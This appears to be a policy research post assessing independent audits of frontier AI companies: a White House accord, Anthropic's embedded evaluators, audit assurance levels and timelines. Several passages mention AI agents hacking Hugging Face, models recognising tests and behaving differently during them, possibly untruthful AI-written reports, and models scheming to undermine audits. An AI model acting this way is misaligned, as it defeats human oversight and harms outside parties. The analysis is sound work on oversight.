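The accord creates no legal duties, although it suggests lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

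The deadlines came on 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is due to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is due to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

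Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The published commitments also set no standard for how thorough the audits must be. In the White House statement, the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which sounds broader than the accord's task of checking whether controls work. But a company could satisfy either description with a very light review.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to check. If the auditor then wanted to see the controls work for six months, as accountants suggest for SOC 2 reports, the observation period would last until the end of July 2027. The companies will also write the standards themselves. Desai also warns that the firm a developer hires might have helped design the controls it is checking.

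The accord therefore guarantees no level of assurance, though a company that chose a good auditor and opened its records could get a thorough audit.

The administration may still add detail. Its task force adopted a charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends on 12 February 2027. Two officials are leading a working group on the accord, and the task force plans to commission a report that covers "model control and accountability". But it didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

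### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic has offered outsiders more access than any of these US laws and agreements requires. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside frontier companies long term. They would have about the same access as the company's own risk team and could publish their findings with limited redactions. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic would adopt this arrangement itself.

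Amodei's main reason was that outsiders can't rely on a company's own reports. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he said in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026).

A week later, Anthropic had arranged to pay Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. In the same announcement, it acknowledged that money from a shared fund or the government would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). METR's team began to receive employee-like access in October. By then, Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked in July.

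Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the companies they evaluate, but that wouldn't remove every conflict of interest. Accenture also helps its clients adopt Claude, under a partnership with Anthropic announced in December 2025, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Amodei compared his plan to bank supervision, but Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert at the University of Wyoming, thinks the comparison is misleading. Bank examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or force management changes, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. She said the evaluators look like an internal compliance department if the company chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions. Her comments appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report.

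Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto but said they can find risks the developer missed and force it to make an informed decision before release.

Hill is right that this isn't bank supervision, but financial auditors can't shut a company down either. Their opinions matter because investors, lenders and regulators act on them. Nobody currently has to act if METR reports that Anthropic's monitoring is weak, and developers have seldom responded publicly to serious findings. A law could require them to answer each serious finding in public, which would give evaluators some influence without letting them block a release.

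Capture is harder to prevent. Hill noted that bank examiners did not stop major bank failures despite their powers, and that critics often accused them of being too close to the banks. Anthropic is using several evaluation organisations, which should help, but it chose all of them.

Anthropic argues that evaluators should study some information privately and publish reasoned conclusions, because the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. That is a good reason to withhold some evidence, but readers of a heavily redacted report, such as METR's October study, can't tell whether Anthropic has withheld too much. A regulator that received the full version could judge that for them.

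Other critics suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI are using safety fears to win rules that would protect them from competition and liability. Hill agrees that constant supervision can favour large companies, which can more easily afford it. A threshold like Illinois's $500 million would reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers.

The METR team's desks and employee-like access resemble the standing presence that AAL-3 calls for. But AAL-3 also requires compute accounting, authority to examine anything and an oversight body, none of which Anthropic has announced. The arrangement could support an AAL-2 audit if Anthropic allowed checks like the computing power check it withdrew from METR's earlier study.

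### Compliance and safety

An auditor can confirm that a company followed all its own rules without learning whether its models are safe. The table shows how checking compliance differs from checking safety.

| Subject | Did the company comply? | Is the system safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous skills | Did staff run the tests in the framework before release? | Would those tests have revealed a dangerous skill? |
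| Model weights | Do staff follow the published security practices? | Could a well-funded thief still copy the weights? |
| Internal use | Did the company send the state its risk summaries? | Could an internal model do serious harm before anyone noticed? |

Auditors can usually answer compliance questions faster than safety questions, because they can compare a record with a written rule. To answer safety questions, they have to test models, attack safeguards and decide how much risk is acceptable. Laws like the one in Illinois leave much of the decision about acceptable risk to the company, which chooses its own risk thresholds.

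The answers can also conflict. Under the Illinois bill, a company that announced a material change to its framework after 40 days instead of 30 would break the law without making any model more dangerous. Another company could follow its framework perfectly but be unsafe because the framework is weak. Compliance still matters for safety, because even an excellent framework does no good if staff ignore it.

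The Illinois bill also brings some questions about safety into the compliance audit. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the ban is in the section that auditors check. So if a company says its risk is low, the auditor may have to examine the evidence. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company could be wrong about its model's safety and still pass the audit.

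## When could high-assurance audits begin, and how good are the estimates?

No law or agreement sets a date for an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit. The only published dates for all four levels seem to be the ones Brundage and colleagues gave in January 2026.

| Level | Estimated readiness date | Condition | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Achievable immediately | None | Several reviews at about this level |
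| AAL-2 | Early to mid-2026 | Investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods | No completed audit |
| AAL-3 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | "if significant investments begin soon" | No known pilot |
| AAL-4 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | The same | No known pilot |

Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the levels again in April in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, but the published summary of their interview has no new dates. Brundage and his co-authors have made small edits to their paper but don't seem to have revised the estimates.

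### What the estimates leave out

Brundage and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at the dates, which steps would lead to AAL-3 by early 2027, or how long each step would take. They also give no probabilities, so "possibly early 2027" could mean a 10% chance or a 50% chance. If AAL-3 audits are still impossible in April 2027, that won't prove the estimate wrong.

The condition is just as hard to check, because it doesn't specify how much investment would be significant or how soon it would have to begin. A funder trying to meet it wouldn't know whether to spend $10 million or $1 billion.

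The meaning of "ready" is also unclear. In January, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 at least "very difficult", but they also thought existing procedures could support pilots. These can both be true, because a first pilot needs one willing company and a few carefully vetted auditors, whereas routine audits need methods and staff for every leading developer. Brundage described AVERI's pilots as a way to get from zero audits to one, so he may have had a first pilot in mind. He also wrote that the field has "a long way to go".

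Even if the AAL-3 date is right, the full results would come much later. If auditors began a multiyear engagement on 1 March 2027, they could report on a training run or release that summer, but they wouldn't complete two years of observation until 1 March 2029.

The AAL-4 date also looks odd because it comes less than a year after the AAL-3 date, so nobody would have finished a multiyear AAL-3 audit by then. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-3 pilots to come first so that the field can learn from them, but their dates leave little time for that.

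### Testing the AAL-2 date

AAL-2 is the only level whose forecast date has passed. Nobody has completed an AAL-2 audit, but that may be because companies haven't allowed one, so checking the two conditions is more informative.

The condition about protecting secrets was partly met, a little late. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that Google DeepMind announced on 27 August, eight weeks after mid-year. In the pilot, Google couldn't see the test questions, and the testers couldn't see the model's weights.

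MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that both sides approved the code in advance. AVERI ran unused questions from a safety test by MLCommons, an industry group, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content.

This was an advance on the 2024 trial with GPT-2. But the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025 that was well behind Google's best by August 2026. The enclave also ran in Google's cloud, so the testers had to trust equipment run by the company they were testing. Tools like this can take a long time to mature. OpenMined has been developing the software since 2017, and it took two years to get from the GPT-2 trial to a test with real secrets.

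However, an AAL-2 audit doesn't require enclaves. Isaac and colleagues note that contracts and promises not to log questions had long kept outside tests confidential. METR has also read Anthropic's private documents without an enclave. A company that trusted its auditors could therefore have met this condition before mid-2026.

The condition about standard methods was not met. AEF-1 doesn't standardise how auditors test a company, and in September Krywko could still find no agreed standard for a rigorous audit.

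The AAL-2 estimate therefore looks too early, though perhaps not by much. If METR's team inside Anthropic had begun a three-month AAL-2 audit when Anthropic announced the new access on 15 October, the audit would finish in mid-January 2027, about when Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready.

One crude way to adjust the later dates is to assume that they will slip in the same proportion as the AAL-2 date. On 15 January 2026, the end of June was 166 days away. By 5 December, 324 days had passed without a completed AAL-2 audit, 1.95 times as many. If the later levels also take 1.95 times as long as expected, AAL-3 moves from the end of March 2027 to May 2028, and AAL-4 from the end of 2027 to November 2029.

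This calculation rests on one data point. It also treats the lack of a completed audit as a lack of readiness, which may make the forecast look less accurate than it was. But the delay is still growing, and the higher levels depend on harder technology, so even the adjusted dates may be too early. They seem more believable than the original dates, but the exact months are too uncertain to plan around.

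### Has the investment begun?

Some of this work has received support. Besides helping to fund AVERI, Coefficient Giving has supported OpenMined's enclave work for several years. Google contributed security, legal and engineering staff to the August pilot, and Anthropic is paying Accenture for evaluators. But no funder seems to have announced anything like the broad research programme that Brundage and colleagues proposed for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

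The cost of one investigation suggests that such a programme would be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's team used about $400,000 of API credits to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and some 1.2 million file fragments on their message board. The investigators used AI to read this material and repeatedly had to ask OpenAI for more capacity. Their limit rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, and then to 400 million.

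That bill alone is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for a whole AAL-1 audit. A standing auditor that spent the same amount every week would spend $20.8 million a year, about five times the $4 million assumed earlier for AAL-3. Routine monitoring should be cheaper than investigating a major incident, and token prices may fall. But the investigators looked mainly at one week of work by one group of agents, and an AAL-3 auditor would have to watch the whole company.

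The investment condition has therefore been only partly met, even on a generous reading. Brundage and colleagues could reasonably say that their early 2027 date no longer applies.

### What has to happen first

A more useful estimate would start from the steps that lead to an audit. The table lists them, with invented lengths for the preparation.

| Step | What it depends on | Length |
|---|---|---|
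| Access agreement | A willing company and a rough list of what auditors will check | 4 months |
| Draft standards | People who understand frontier AI and auditing | 6 months |
| Auditors | Money to hire them, and the company's agreement to vet them | 9 months |
| New tools | Money, engineers and eventually a real data centre for tests | 18 months |
| First pilot | The agreement, draft standards, auditors and enough tools to begin | 2 years |
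| Routine audits | Lessons from pilots, final standards, an oversight body and many more auditors | – |

Some of these steps depend on one another. Engineers can build a chip monitor in a laboratory, but they can't show that it works across 100,000 chips until a company lets them into its data centre. The company may not let them in until it has seen the monitor work. Similarly, people writing standards need experience from pilots, but auditors need some standards before they can start a pilot. The solution is to begin with draft standards and small tests, then improve both during the first audit.

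If all the preparation starts at once, the pilot can begin when the slowest step is finished. If each step waits for the previous one, the lengths add up:

- in parallel: wait = longest step
- in sequence: wait = sum of all steps

The next table shows when the pilot would begin, with and without new tools, if the work starts on 1 January 2027. The third column shows what would happen if negotiating the access agreement took a year instead of four months.

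| Schedule | Pilot begins | With the slower agreement | Two years of observation end, without that delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods, in parallel | October 2027 | January 2028 | October 2029 |
| Existing methods, in sequence | August 2028 | April 2029 | August 2030 |
| New tools, in parallel | July 2028 | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| New tools, in sequence | February 2030 | October 2030 | February 2032 |

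With new tools, doing the steps in sequence delays the pilot by 19 months, even though no step takes longer than before. The slower agreement adds eight months if the steps are done in sequence, but causes no delay if the lawyers can negotiate while the engineers build the tools.

The real schedule would probably fall somewhere in between, because some steps depend on others. Waiting for the new tools before starting any pilot looks like a mistake. Auditors could begin with interviews, code review and chip counts, then add each tool when it works. The early part of such a pilot would give less assurance than a full AAL-3 audit, and the auditors should say so in their reports.

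A company that already has auditors inside could move faster. Anthropic has an access agreement with METR and a team in place, so the draft standards might be the slowest remaining step. On the invented figures, a pilot there could begin in July 2027. But Anthropic would have to widen the agreement considerably, and METR's six people are too few for the whole job.

None of these schedules includes an oversight body, which a full AAL-3 audit needs. Even at the PCAOB's pace, a new body wouldn't publish its first inspection reports until early 2029. A pilot could start without an oversight body, but routine AAL-3 audits before 2029 look unlikely.

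### Estimates for treaty-grade checks

Some estimates for checking international agreements also bear on AAL-4. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues thought a few years of intense work could be enough to make such checks possible for data centres. If "a few" means three and the work had started immediately, it would finish in mid-2028. Late 2027 would be only a little sooner, after about two and a half years.

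Brundage is an author of both papers, so their similar dates do less to confirm each other than independent estimates would. Neither estimate allows for a slow start. If the intense work begins in January 2027 and takes three years, it will end in January 2030.

Scher and Thiergart give a range of two to five years for secure processors, which is late 2026 to late 2029 when counted from November 2024. Late 2027 falls within that range, but an AAL-4 auditor needs several such tools to work together. If any one of them took the full five years, the auditor would have to wait for it or work without it.

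AAL-4 also requires strong protection against spies. In a 2024 report on securing model weights, the research organisation RAND concluded that stopping the most capable attackers would require much more investment over the coming years. Attackers who can break into a company's most protected systems may also be able to alter the logs and monitors that auditors rely on, which could undermine an audit.

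AAL-4 by late 2027 therefore seems very unlikely. A limited trial of some AAL-4 tools, for instance in one data centre at a cooperating company, is much more plausible by then.

### Reasons for optimism

A first AAL-3 pilot needs only one company's consent. A year ago, METR mostly reviewed documents that companies sent it. Now it has desks at Anthropic, and several companies are arranging to bring outsiders in. If one company completes a pilot without leaking secrets or delaying its products much, competitors will find it harder to argue that such audits are impractical.

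Demand for auditors is also growing for reasons beyond the White House accord. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. This could attract established firms. Brundage told Kahn that accounting, assurance and testing companies, or start-ups, might take on the work.

AI systems have become much better at mathematics and programming since January, so they could also help build the tools. If AI cut the time for new tools from 18 months to six, the pilot in the parallel schedule would begin in October 2027 instead of July 2028. It couldn't begin sooner, because hiring and vetting the auditors would still take nine months.

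A serious accident could speed up the rest. Congress passed the law that created the PCAOB within months of Enron's collapse, and an AI disaster might make companies and lawmakers equally willing to act, though rules written in a hurry might be poor.

### Reasons to expect delay

Much of the new demand is for auditors of some kind, and a company can meet it with an audit well below AAL-3. The United States is keeping to self-regulation for the major developers, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. CalMatters reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of audits, so a good law may take time.

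Companies may also refuse the parts of an audit that matter most, as Anthropic did with METR's compute check. A company would have to change its attitude quickly to sign an agreement in four months. Competition makes that harder, because the first company to open everything to auditors takes a risk that its rivals avoid.

Audits are getting harder. Brundage and Rozenshtein discussed what they called the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. AI models can also recognise tests, and auditors are finding this harder to detect. A method that would have given high assurance in January 2026 might not do so in 2028, so auditors could make steady progress and still fall behind the models.

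More automation won't necessarily solve this. METR's investigators depended on AI to read the Hugging Face transcripts, but Hall and Thompson report that they still had doubts at the end about whether its reports were truthful. Investigators can check the most important claims by hand for one incident, but that would be much harder for an auditor who has to watch a whole company for two years.

The reasons for delay seem stronger for routine audits than for a first pilot. One determined company could solve most of the pilot's problems by giving enough access, but it can't create an oversight body or train a profession of auditors on its own. A first AAL-3 pilot in late 2027 or 2028 looks realistic if a company commits to one soon. A pilot in early 2027 would require preparation to be well under way already, and no company has announced any.

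### Would the audits arrive in time?

High-assurance audits would be most useful before AI systems become capable of doing catastrophic damage. Several well-known researchers expect very capable systems soon:

- Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.
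- Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, a lower bar than Hassabis's. The estimate appears in Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).
- Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia quotes him in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026).

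These forecasts describe different events, so they can't simply be averaged. The table compares them with the fastest schedule above, in which a pilot with existing methods begins in October 2027.

| Forecast | Date | Progress of the pilot by then |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's Minimal AGI | Before 2028 (65% chance) | Three months at most |
| Hassabis's AGI | October 2028 to October 2029 | One to two years |
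| Christiano's period of high risk | Up to November 2029 | Just over two years at the end |

If Legg is right, the auditors will probably have almost no experience when Minimal AGI arrives. Hassabis's dates would give them more time, but only at the one company in the pilot. If the pilot has to wait for new tools and each step has to wait for the previous one, the pilot will begin after all three periods have ended.

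The AI forecasts could easily be wrong too. Hassabis and Legg work for a company trying to build AGI, and Christiano gave no figure for "high". If capable systems are ten years away, even the slowest schedule would leave time for several rounds of audits. But even a modest chance that these forecasts are right is enough reason to start early, because the preparation would cost little compared with the damage a catastrophe would do.

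Time may be short. METR reached a reassuring conclusion about Anthropic in October mainly because Anthropic's models had limited abilities, and that reason would no longer hold for more capable models.

The models may also become better at deceiving auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought there were "at least a few months" before AI systems could carry out very sophisticated schemes to undermine an audit. That estimate was a minimum, but it was shorter than the year or two they expected the auditing methods to need.

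Lower-level audits could still help in the meantime. If an AAL-2 audit in 2027 led a company to fix careless testing or weak security, that would also reduce the risk from more capable models.

Companies also have some control over whether high-assurance audits or much more capable models come first. A developer could promise not to train or use a much more capable model until AAL-3 auditors were working inside the company. A delay in the audits would then delay the model, which would give the developer a strong reason to finish the access agreement quickly. A single company might fear falling behind its rivals, so the promise would be easier to keep if several companies made it together.
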